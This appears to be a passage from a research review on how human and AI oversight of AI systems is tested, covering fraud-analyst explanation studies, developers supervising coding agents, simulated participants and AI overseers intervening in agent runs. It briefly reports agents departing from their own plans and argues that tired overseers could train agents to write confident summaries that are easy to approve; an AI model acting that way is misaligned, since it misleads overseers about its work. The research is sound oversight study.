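A test can't distinguish between two interfaces if people catch every mistake with both or no mistakes with either. Visible failures tend to be too easy to catch, and some silent defects are too hard. In the coding study, the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Comparing two interfaces on the same mistakes is safer than treating either success rate as an estimate of how people will perform at work.

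Tests work best with mistakes that the current AI system makes and that experts have identified independently of the participants. Planted mistakes are useful for testing rare and serious failures, which might not occur naturally during a short study. But researchers should report results for the two kinds separately, because a method that catches bugs planted by contractors may miss those an AI is likely to make.

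Participants should also have to say what is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides solutions to difficult problems, with errors that experts have checked or described. Some of the flawed solutions came from experts and others from language models. It also includes arguments that correctly judge whether a computer program works but fail to identify its real errors. Anyone who scored only the verdict would mark these arguments as correct. An overseer who reasons this way might correctly reject one faulty output but accept another with a similar mistake.

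Finally, the participant must be able to find the evidence with the time and tools that a real overseer would have. For example, if the agent's record leaves out the aquarium's youth price, a participant can't find it by reading the record, but one with access to the aquarium's website could look it up. A test that removes that access measures something different from one that allows it, even if the agent made the same mistake.

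## Studies with professionals on realistic work

Most participants in the laboratory tests were students or online workers, and even the programmers checked code that a researcher had chosen. Trained staff doing their own jobs know the subject, see errors at the normal rate and face the consequences of a wrong decision. Few researchers have tested explanations on such people, partly because their time is hard to get. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recall that the fraud analysts in one of their studies had to leave their daily work to take part.

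That study was the second of two that used the same three analysts, online retailer and AI model, but their conclusions differed. Comparing them is an unusual chance to see how much an experiment's design affects its result.

### Three analysts and a balanced sample

The retailer's model scores every payment for fraud risk. Software approves the low-risk payments and declines the high-risk ones, and analysts decide on those in between. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested the analysts on past payments from this middle band, which the retailer already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. Half were fraudulent.

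In the first of the experiment's three stages, the analysts saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address and the time since the customer's last purchase. In the second they also saw the model's risk score. In the third they also saw a feature attribution, which listed the six facts that had most influenced the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The methods LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter produced these lists.

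| What the analysts saw | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 36% | 16% | 62% | 60 seconds |
| Details and score | 25% | 20% | 51% | 45 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 27% | 10% | 59% | 50 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 26% | 13% | 57% | 43 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 31% | 12% | 60% | 46 seconds |

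The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. With the score alone, the analysts' accuracy was barely above the 50% they would have achieved by approving every payment.

The evidence for explanations is weaker than it looks in the table. Jesus and colleagues report that no explanation method was significantly more accurate than the score alone. They chose a sample size to detect differences of about 15 percentage points, but the gains were between 5 and 9. Pooling the three methods gives a gain of about 7 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 15. A real benefit is quite possible, but the experiment didn't establish one. Some later descriptions make the result sound firmer than it was.

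### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. It kept the real fraud rate of 15% among reviewed payments. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague instead of having to approve or decline it. Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.

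The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One listed six facts picked at random from those the model used. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If a real explanation helps only because any list makes people look more carefully, a placebo should help just as much.

The most important change was to the measure of success. Accuracy treats a missed $2,000 fraud and a wrongly blocked $10 sale as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of the possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer:

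percent dollar regret = (losses from blocked legitimate sales + losses from missed frauds) ÷ value of all legitimate sales

The researchers set the costs using the retailer's data and the analysts' advice. A legitimate $100 sale is worth $400, because the customer will probably spend another $300 in later years. Blocking it costs $80. Half the time the customer gives up on the purchase, an expected loss of $50, and one time in ten the customer never returns, an expected loss of $30. Missing a $100 fraud costs $300, since the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. (The paper prints this last setting as −3, but the formula needs a positive number.)

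Suppose 100 payments of $100 each include 15 frauds. The legitimate sales are worth 85 × $400 = $34,000. Someone who approves every payment is right 85% of the time and loses 15 × $300 = $4,500, a regret of 13%. An analyst who stops eight of the frauds but blocks ten good sales is right only 83% of the time, but loses 7 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $2,900, a regret of 8.5%. The retailer should prefer the analyst despite the lower accuracy. At these costs, declining a payment saves money on average once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%.

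| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Regret | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 seconds |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 seconds |
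| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 seconds |
| With random facts | 82.7% | 9.0% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 seconds |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 9.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 seconds |

LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven conditions and the worst regret. Neither figure differed significantly from the score alone, so LIME can't be called better or worse, but the results show how accuracy and regret can rank the same condition differently. With LIME, the analysts blocked fewer good payments and missed more frauds. In the example of 100 equal payments, that would mean about 3.4 fewer blocked sales, saving roughly $270, and 1.6 more missed frauds, costing roughly $480. The analysts' sensitivity hardly changed, with a d′ of about 1.1 compared with 1.2 for the score alone, and they had mostly become more willing to approve payments.

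Participants did as well with random facts as with real explanations on both accuracy and regret. The researchers also recalculated regret with many other cost settings, counting a missed fraud as one to six times the payment's value, and found no significant difference between conditions in any of them.

These results show no benefit from explanations, but they are too imprecise to show that explanations had no effect. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts declined 49% of them with the score alone and about 39% with a real explanation, and a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 3. Explanations could have made the analysts miss many more frauds, but the study was too small to establish this.

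The clearest effect was that analysts took significantly longer with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. The average times are harder to interpret because the researchers added ten minutes for every escalated payment. If the published averages include this penalty, as the description implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save came from fewer escalations. Without the penalty, the score saved about six seconds per payment, and the real explanations added between four and eleven seconds.

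### Confidence rose without better decisions

After each payment, the analysts rated their confidence. They gave the top rating, meaning they were sure, for 12% of payments when they saw only the payment's details and 24% when they also saw the score. With explanations, the share was 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and highest, at 36%, for LIME, which had the worst regret of the three.

With the placebo explanations, the analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone, and they rated the information on the screen as worse than when they had no explanation. They could evidently tell a sensible list of facts from a silly one, but they didn't act on this. They escalated fewer payments with the placebos than with any real explanation, although lower confidence should have led them to ask for help more often.

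A company that chose an explanation by asking its analysts would therefore have chosen one that slowed them down or, at best, made no difference. Ratings of trust and preference also predicted decisions poorly in the meal experiments, and this result extends that finding to people who know the job.

Chen and Talwalkar describe a similar result from a sister project on matching scientific papers to reviewers. Because recruiting professionals had proved hard, they worked with an expert on peer review to design a simplified task for other participants. An AI highlighted the passages behind its suggested matches. Most participants said the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions with them than with the AI's scores alone. Task-specific highlights, which marked similar passages in the two documents instead of explaining the model, improved decisions. This fits the theoretical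 argument that people who can already see a model's output need information about the task more than information about the model.

### Why the two fraud studies disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute their "drastically different conclusions" to a more realistic design. They changed many things at once, so we can't tell from their experiment which change mattered, but the published rates allow a partial check. If the analysts in the first study had declined the same shares of frauds and legitimate payments in a sample with 15% fraud, and all payments had been the same size, their accuracy and regret would have been as follows.

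| First study | Published accuracy (50% fraud) | Recalculated accuracy (15% fraud) | Recalculated regret (15% fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 77% | 11.6% |
| Details and score | 51% | 72% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 59% | 80% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 78% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 60% | 79% | 11.5% |

Adjusting only for the real fraud rate reverses one of the first study's main findings. Analysts who saw only the payment details were the most accurate in the balanced sample, but at the real fraud rate, analysts using any of the three explanation methods would have been more accurate. The analysts with explanations declined fewer legitimate payments, which matters more when most payments are legitimate.

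But explanations still appear to help after the base rate and the measure are changed. In the recalculated figures, they raise accuracy by 6 to 8 points and lower regret by 1.4 to 2.3 compared with the score alone. The second study found no similar benefit because its analysts did much better with the score alone, which left less for explanations to improve. They declined 49% of the frauds, compared with 25% in the first study, and declined fewer legitimate payments.

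The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by 6 in the second, so its effect changed more than the effect of explanations did. Both teams counted their result as significant, but at a lenient threshold of 0.10, which one comparison in ten would pass by chance.

One plausible reason is that the analysts brought their working habits into the first experiment. When they saw only the details, they declined about 26% of payments in the first study and 22% in the second, even though fraud was more than three times as common in the first. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud may do badly on a balanced sample. If so, making errors more common affects how well participants perform as well as the arithmetic of their scores. A laboratory task in which half the answers are wrong may then be most misleading when the participants are experts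 with settled expectations.

The option to escalate may also have helped, because analysts could hand off some of the hardest cases. By the second study, the analysts had already reviewed hundreds of payments under experimental conditions, so practice may have helped too.

### What three analysts cannot settle

The study included all three analysts available for this work. The researchers randomly assigned payments to conditions and used regression models to allow for differences between the analysts, and the main results held. These steps support the comparison between conditions for these three analysts, but they don't show how others would respond. The interviews suggest that responses vary. One analyst used explanations to decide which parts of the record to look at, another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and a third read and double-checked them.

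The order of the conditions is a more serious weakness. In both studies everyone saw the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations. In the second study SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last. Anything that changed over time, such as practice or boredom, could be mistaken for an effect of the display. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos, which would explain why they were slower with SHAP than with random facts. Order can't easily explain the confidence ratings, which rose with the real explanations and then fell with the placebos. Mixing all the displays within each working session would have avoided most of the problem without more people.

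The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, whereas at work they regularly learn which ones were wrong. They told the researchers that they might trust explanations more if the screen showed how accurate similar explanations had been. In an experiment lasting several months, analysts might benefit from the explanations, or they might stop reading them.

Both studies also cover only one part of oversight. The analysts judged payments the model was unsure about, so they could not correct its confident mistakes among the 82% of payments it approved automatically. Catching those mistakes would require a different kind of check, perhaps reviewing a random sample of approved payments.

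### What the fraud studies imply for proxy tasks

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that predicting a model's output is neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions with it. They rely on the meal experiments for this claim, and their own data can't test it because no analyst did a prediction task. The fraud studies are better evidence against relying on users' opinions of whether an explanation helps, or on plain accuracy in an artificially balanced sample.

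The closest available comparison is between separate studies. LIME helped Hase and Bansal's students predict the outputs of a model that used tabular data. The fraud model also uses tabular data, but LIME gave the analysts no measurable benefit. Explanations were also of little use in simulations of the fraud task where software replaced the analysts. The students and analysts differed in almost every other respect, so this is only a hint that success in forward simulation may not carry over to fraud review. To test this, researchers could ask fraud analysts to predict the model's score from the payment details before and after a training session with each explanation, and then measure their regret on new payments.

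Studies with real experts and real data can also fail to isolate the effect of an explanation. In an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists judged from records of past operations whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall dangerously low. They did better with an AI system that explained its warnings than without it. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, nobody saw the warnings without the explanations, so the benefit may have come entirely from the warnings.

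### How developers oversee coding agents

Fraud analysts make one decision at a time about a finished case, whereas a developer working with a coding agent has to decide how much freedom to give it, whether its plan is sound, which of its changes to read and when to stop reading. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day, in July and August 2025. The interviews help show which parts of this work the usual proxy tasks leave out.

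Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take and restricted it to a safe environment. They then worked out a plan with it and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, perhaps because most of these pieces took it a minute or less.

Afterwards the developers compared the old and new code file by file, ran tests, or had another AI model review the result. How closely they looked depended on what was at stake. One developer working on a large shared system said, "I approve every single line", while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. After each correction, the developer had to review the code again, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the problem.

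The researchers found four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing finished work. Experiments described earlier give reasons to worry about each of them.

| Shortcut | Evidence that it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Oota and colleagues found that agents often departed from their own plans |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed only 39% of the defects that the supplied checks missed |
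| Skimming the changes, summaries or reasoning | People reviewing a web agent accepted wrong results because its process seemed reasonable |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Recchia and colleagues' participants did no better than someone who accepted every answer |

One developer explained the first shortcut by saying, "I don't care what it does in between." Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month before. He had read every line and thought they "looked legit". A third gave the same request to two agents and was more confident if they agreed. Agreement justifies more confidence only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

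These shortcuts resemble a researcher's choice of proxy task. The developer replaces a hard question, whether the code is right, with an easier one, such as whether the plan is sensible or the tests pass. This works as long as the two questions usually have the same answer. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if the tests captured everything the customer wanted, but he insisted that a human must take full responsibility for the tests, so people would still be overseeing the work through the tests.

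*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) takes a less favorable view of tests, arguing that they scale poorly in real use and may not suit the task or the user's expertise. It proposes that agents instead produce whatever makes a particular job easiest to check. For a web page, that might be a picture of the page, and for a program that processes data, a short note on how it handled missing values. It leaves open how to measure whether such aids help.

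*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) gives a more flattering picture of developers. It draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, and reports that they plan before building and validate everything an agent produces. This may not contradict the interviews, because a developer who runs the tests and skims the changes could honestly describe that as validation. As in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, developers may check a lot without catching many errors.

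### Are the laboratory tasks too artificial?

According to the interview study, most experiments on oversight use "mostly artificial verification tasks". This criticism is fair about what the experiments leave out. A participant who receives one finished answer and has to find the error doesn't choose which answers to inspect, set limits for the AI in advance or review the work again after a correction. An interface could help with that task and still do little for a developer whose main problem is deciding what to check more closely.

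The interviews also give some support to the proxy tasks. Developers routinely judge plans, and prediction also matters to them. One developer said that a sense of what the agent usually gets right or wrong helped him decide how to guide it, and others gave the agent less detail when a task had a well-known solution. The theoretical case for forward simulation is also strongest for deciding what to delegate.

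The interviews can't show whether developers who predict agents well, or judge plans well, let fewer bugs through, because the researchers counted no errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and nearly all were heavy users with few limits on cost. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, and developers who leave agents to run for hours may work differently. A follow-up could give such developers the laboratory tasks and examine the bugs later found in code they had approved.

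### When oversight wears down the overseer

A test that predicts performance today may not predict it in six months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice, and so is least prepared when something goes wrong and they have to step in.

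Agents may make this worse in ways other than tiring people with repeated approval requests. Developers who no longer write the code find it harder to understand, and one in the interview study struggled to change a font size in code that an agent had written. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers of AI systems treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, tired overseers will teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

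The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Some of its evidence comes from studies of other uses of AI, such as one of brain activity in people writing essays, and from users' own accounts of losing focus. It also draws on the developer interviews, and Samir Passi worked on both papers, so the two aren't independent. The claim that people lose skills they stop using is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly an agent's overseers get worse at catching its mistakes.

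Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that somebody has to authorise. The second is that better explanations will help. They reply that these may help, but not much if a person is too tired to read them. The third is that better training will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this training often depends on human ratings, which become less reliable as the raters pay less attention. The first reply is the weakest, because a difference between two tools doesn't show that people can't learn to use the newer one well.

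If the paper is right about fatigue and lost skills, a single laboratory session could rank interfaces wrongly. A display that makes people work hard might outperform a less demanding one in a 20-minute experiment but do worse by the end of a day because it exhausts them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, planting known errors in an agent's output at work and recording whether the overseer catches them. This is mainly meant as a warning sign, so that a person who misses several errors gets a break or more training. The records could also supply the data that studies of proxy tasks lack. If an overseer was given four planted errors a day for 20 working days and caught 60 of the 80, their hit rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 83%. An employer could compare these rates with the same people's earlier scores on prediction, plan validation and error detection,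 or randomly assign interfaces to see which one keeps the rate from falling.

The paper warns that employers could turn such a programme into surveillance, and that people may learn to pass the measure without overseeing any better. Overseers might, for example, learn to recognise the style of the planted errors and miss the agent's own. If overseers missed a planted error, the employer would also have to remove it before it did any harm, which is easy in a draft report but much harder when the agent sends payments or deletes files.

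## Studies that put software in the place of participants

Checking whether the same explanation works best on every task takes many participants. An experiment with five explanations, four tasks and 20 people per combination would need 400 people. Some researchers therefore replace the participants with software, which can test dozens of combinations cheaply. The results apply to people only if people and software benefit from the same explanations, so researchers need to check the results against human data.

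### Training a program on what participants would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called SimEvals. The researcher builds a dataset in which each entry contains exactly what a participant would see, such as a person's details and a LIME explanation, and the correct answer. The researcher then trains a program on some of the entries, much as participants practise with feedback, and tests it on new ones. Repeating this with other explanations shows which contains the most usable information for the task. This measure is closer to what Guo and colleagues' framework calls an explanation's theoretic value than to the explanation's effect on real people.

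The researchers tried three tasks. In forward simulation, the program predicted a model's output about someone's income. In counterfactual reasoning, it judged whether a model would price a piece of furniture higher if the furniture were longer. In model debugging, it judged whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced some high earners' real ages. For the last two tasks, the researchers also tested 20 online workers with each explanation. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results.

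| Explanation | Forward: program | Forward: people | Counterfactual: program | Counterfactual: people | Debugging: program | Debugging: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 82% | 100% | 69% | 76% | 48% |
| SHAP | 99% | – | 65% | 41% | 100% | 67% |
| GAM | 99% | – | 64% | 46% | 100% | 64% |
| Anchors | 94% | 76% | – | – | – | – |
| None | 89% | 71% | 60% | 49% | 67% | 41% |

A generalized additive model (GAM) is simple enough to show how each input contributes to its output. The program's scores come from the largest amount of data the researchers gave it.

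No explanation method was best on all three tasks. LIME was by far the best of the three methods for counterfactual reasoning but the worst for debugging. The online workers' results show the same reversal, and the difference between LIME and SHAP was statistically significant among them in both tasks. The three methods scored almost the same on forward simulation, so that task would have given a designer little help in choosing one for debugging. But the tasks also used different data, which may explain part of the reversal. Debugging is also only loosely related to oversight, because it involves judging a whole model and not a particular output that someone could stop.

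The program and the people agreed on the best explanations in every task, but the agreement on forward simulation is weaker than it looks. Hase and Bansal's figures for the income data combine results from forward simulation and counterfactual prediction. In their forward test, participants predicted without seeing an explanation of the case, whereas the program received one. Its LIME explanation also included LIME's estimate of the model's output. When the researchers removed that estimate and trained the program on 16 examples, its accuracy fell from 94% to 86%, below the 89% it reached with Anchors.

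Smaller differences didn't carry over to people, as Chen and colleagues warn. In counterfactual reasoning, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with a GAM, and slightly better with a GAM than with no explanation. People's average scores were in the opposite order. With SHAP they were right only 41% of the time (95% interval 35% to 48%), which is worse than guessing, although not significantly worse than people did without explanations. Some may have assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more, which SHAP doesn't guarantee. A program trained on thousands of correct answers learns to disregard scores that don't help. Such simulations can therefore identify explanations with little useful information, but may miss those that mislead people.

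### Simulated fraud analysts

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, applied SimEvals to the payments from Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud-detection study. For each display, they trained a program on 1,000 payments and tested it on 500 others that the analysts had judged with that display. The table shows regret, the share of possible revenue lost to mistakes.

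| Display | Fraud model on its own | Program | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and score | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

No explanation gave the program a statistically significant advantage over the score alone, which matches the result for the analysts. But both studies were small, so both could easily have missed a real difference. The 90% interval for the program without explanations ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, so the test could have missed even a large benefit. On average, the program did better with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than without them, while the analysts did slightly worse.

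Each display was also tested on different payments, so the fraud model's regret (first column of figures) varied from 10.2% to 16.4% even though the model doesn't use the explanations. Its regret was highest on the LIME payments, so LIME's poor results with both the program and the analysts may reflect a harder set of payments.

The program, which was trained to stand in for the analysts, also didn't make the same individual decisions as they did. Given one payment that an analyst had called fraudulent and one that the analyst hadn't, it rated the first as riskier 68% to 73% of the time, depending on the explanation. The fraud model's score was higher for the first payment 70% to 73% of the time, so the program predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the score did.

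Simulation may be more useful for finding ideas to test. Martin and colleagues tried hiding the payment's 112 details and keeping only the score and the explanation. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (from 7.1% to 7.2%) but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A shorter display might save analysts time, but the researchers didn't test it with analysts and only interviewed them about which details mattered.

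### Explanations built for different tasks

SimEvals can show that LIME beats SHAP on a task, but not why. Nofshin and colleagues' simulation method, XAIsim2real, instead compares four types of explanation, each built to have particular properties: faithful, robust (changing little between similar cases), sparse (mentioning few features), and both sparse and robust.

The simulated user was a small decision tree that could apply at most two yes-or-no tests in a row. It learned from only ten examples and, as a person might, rounded numbers to one significant figure. A second version, meant to represent people in a hurry, used only the two features with the largest weights. Besides the two prediction tasks, the simulated user did one that resembles oversight, judging whether the AI relied on a forbidden feature, such as an applicant's gender in a loan decision.

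They then tested the simulation's forecasts on people, using a story about treating aliens so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge.

| Task | Best explanation in the simulation | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat all three other types |
| Counterfactual prediction | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse |
| Forward simulation | Faithful or sparse | Faithful clearly beat only the sparse and robust type |
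| Forward simulation under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences |

The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven held among all participants and 13 among the better-scoring half of each group, and none reversed. The abstract's claim that the method "accurately predicts user preferences across three tasks" is too strong for these results. Of the 287 people recruited, only 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about ten for each combination of task and explanation. The better-scoring half of each group was about five people, chosen by the same scores the researchers were comparing. The researchers had also favoured test questions on which the simulated user succeeded only with the explanation predicted to do better, which made the predictions more likely to hold.

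Even so, the experiment gives some evidence that a prediction task can favour the wrong design. Robust explanations looked best for counterfactual prediction, but people who had to spot a forbidden feature did better with faithful ones. The difference between the tasks may not fully explain this result, because the human experiment used a different artificial AI for each task, and the best type of explanation also depends on the AI.

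People may also have done well for a different reason than the software did. In counterfactual prediction, many participants who were given robust explanations ignored them and worked out the pattern from the practice examples. The explanations barely changed from case to case, which perhaps made them easy to ignore.

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tried to reproduce such habits. The researchers asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's outputs, then turned the strategies they heard into software. Some students looked only at which features the explanation marked as important and ignored the features' values. A program trained for accuracy would be unlikely to learn this flawed strategy. Other students became confused and stopped using the explanation.

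The software predicts by recalling earlier examples, giving more weight to those that are similar and recent. An example's weight is proportional to t^(−λ), where t is the time since the example and λ sets how fast memories fade. With λ = 0.5, for instance, an example from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago. This software matched people's predictions better than standard machine-learning programs did. So did the model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues built for their wine and mushroom experiment. Their model also chose between strategies by weighing likely accuracy against time. Both models cover only prediction tasks, so they can't be used to forecast whether someone would reject a wrong output.

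### Language models as simulated users

A language model can play a participant in an oversight study without special training, but *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers depend on the assigned persona, the wording of the prompt and even the order of the options. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) recommend checking the models against people in every new application. The AI judges in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* appeared to gain far more from explanations than the students did, which is a good reason to follow that advice.

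*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) tests this question using Rel-A.I., an experiment by Zhou and colleagues. In that experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to use the AI's hidden answer or look up the answer themselves. The published results give the share who relied on the AI for each of five subjects at each of three levels of expressed certainty, or 15 rates in all.

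The best simulated user, Mistral Small, missed these reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, for example, people relied on it 90% of the time and Mistral Small 43%. The simulation was also too inaccurate to show in which subject areas people over-trust an AI, even if only the differences between areas matter and not the overall level. Its error in those differences averaged 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming that the subject area makes no difference. Repeating the study with people would produce an expected error of about 3.5 points.

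At moderate certainty, people relied on the AI 7 points more for abstract algebra than for philosophy, while Mistral Small relied on it 17 points less. Mistral Small did capture the largest effect, relying more on confident wording than hesitant wording in all five subjects, but greatly underestimated its size. Giving the simulated users varied personalities didn't solve the problem. For Phi 3.5 mini, this reduced the error in the overall rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

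The 3.5-point benchmark is calculated as if each choice were independent, because Zhou and colleagues didn't publish individual participants' decisions. Wang and Hu also had to reconstruct which wording went with which question. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better. Rel-A.I. also hides the complete answer from participants, so even a perfect simulation of it would show how readily people rely on an AI, but not whether they reject its mistakes.

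### AI overseers that diagnose and intervene

Researchers can also use software as the overseer whose abilities they want to measure. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (October 2026) tested whether AI models that are good at explaining an agent's failure afterwards are also good at preventing it. The agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as calculating refunds for late deliveries.

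In the diagnosis task, the overseer reads the full record of a run it knows failed and proposes a replacement for one action. In the live task, the overseer watches the run as it happens and can replace one action before the agent does something irreversible, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. The overseer doesn't know whether the run will fail, and the test includes runs that would have succeeded.

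Software then restores the shop to its state just before the chosen step, makes the replacement and lets the agent continue five times. The score is:

success rate with the replacement − success rate with the agent's original action

In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a proper email about compensation. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five after the original action, for a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the original action, for a score of −60 points.

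Four models did both tasks on the same 62 failing runs.

| Overseer | Diagnosis afterwards | Live intervention | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) |

Performance at diagnosis matched performance at live intervention for some models but not all. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked second of the four at diagnosis and last at live intervention, and it was the only model whose score dropped significantly. The rank correlation between the two tasks is 0.2, but four models are too few to estimate it usefully. The intervals for the other three models are also too wide to show that their scores on the two tasks are equal.

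GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only three of 25 successful ones, which would give it an excellent hit rate and a low false alarm rate. Its corrections were less effective. In 81% of the failing runs it made the agent read a document or look up a record, compared with 41% to 48% for the other live overseers. It tended to do so early, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. Overseers might therefore rank differently if they only had to halt the agent than if they had to correct its work.

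The overseer models might have been reacting to which agent they were watching, because most of the successful runs came from one strong agent and all the failures came from weaker ones. Canale and Soulis checked this with extra successful runs by the weaker agents. The overseers interrupted these runs less often than the strong agent's successes (8% versus 18%), so they were probably reacting to the work itself. But all the runs came from one simulated shop, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

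No people took part, and people would probably behave differently. A run contained 17 irreversible actions on average, and the models answered a separate request before each one until they intervened. People may tire of such requests or approve an action just to get on with other work, which did not apply to the models. About 71% of the runs were heading for failure, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer. The gap between explaining a failure afterwards and preventing it could therefore be much larger for people than it was for most of these models.

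## Surveys of the research literature

To check a proxy task against real decisions, researchers need people to perform the task and make the decisions, but most papers on explainable AI report no human studies. Several teams have counted the papers that do, and others have pooled results from experiments on people working with AI.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months with a librarian refining a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 also mentioned some kind of human testing in their titles or abstracts. They read these 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people in some way.

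The other 109 relevant papers had no human test, even though their wording suggested one. Some compared the AI's output with labels that people had written earlier. Others argued that their method was explainable by design and so didn't need a test.

The 0.7% figure is probably too low. To pass the narrower search, a title or abstract had to use a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The published list doesn't include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants". It would also have missed a paper that described its participants only in the main text. If one in a hundred of the 18,001 papers that dropped out at this stage had tested people, the count would more than double. Deciding whether a paper used human evaluators "gets messy real fast", according to Nora Smith,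 one of the researchers, in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*.

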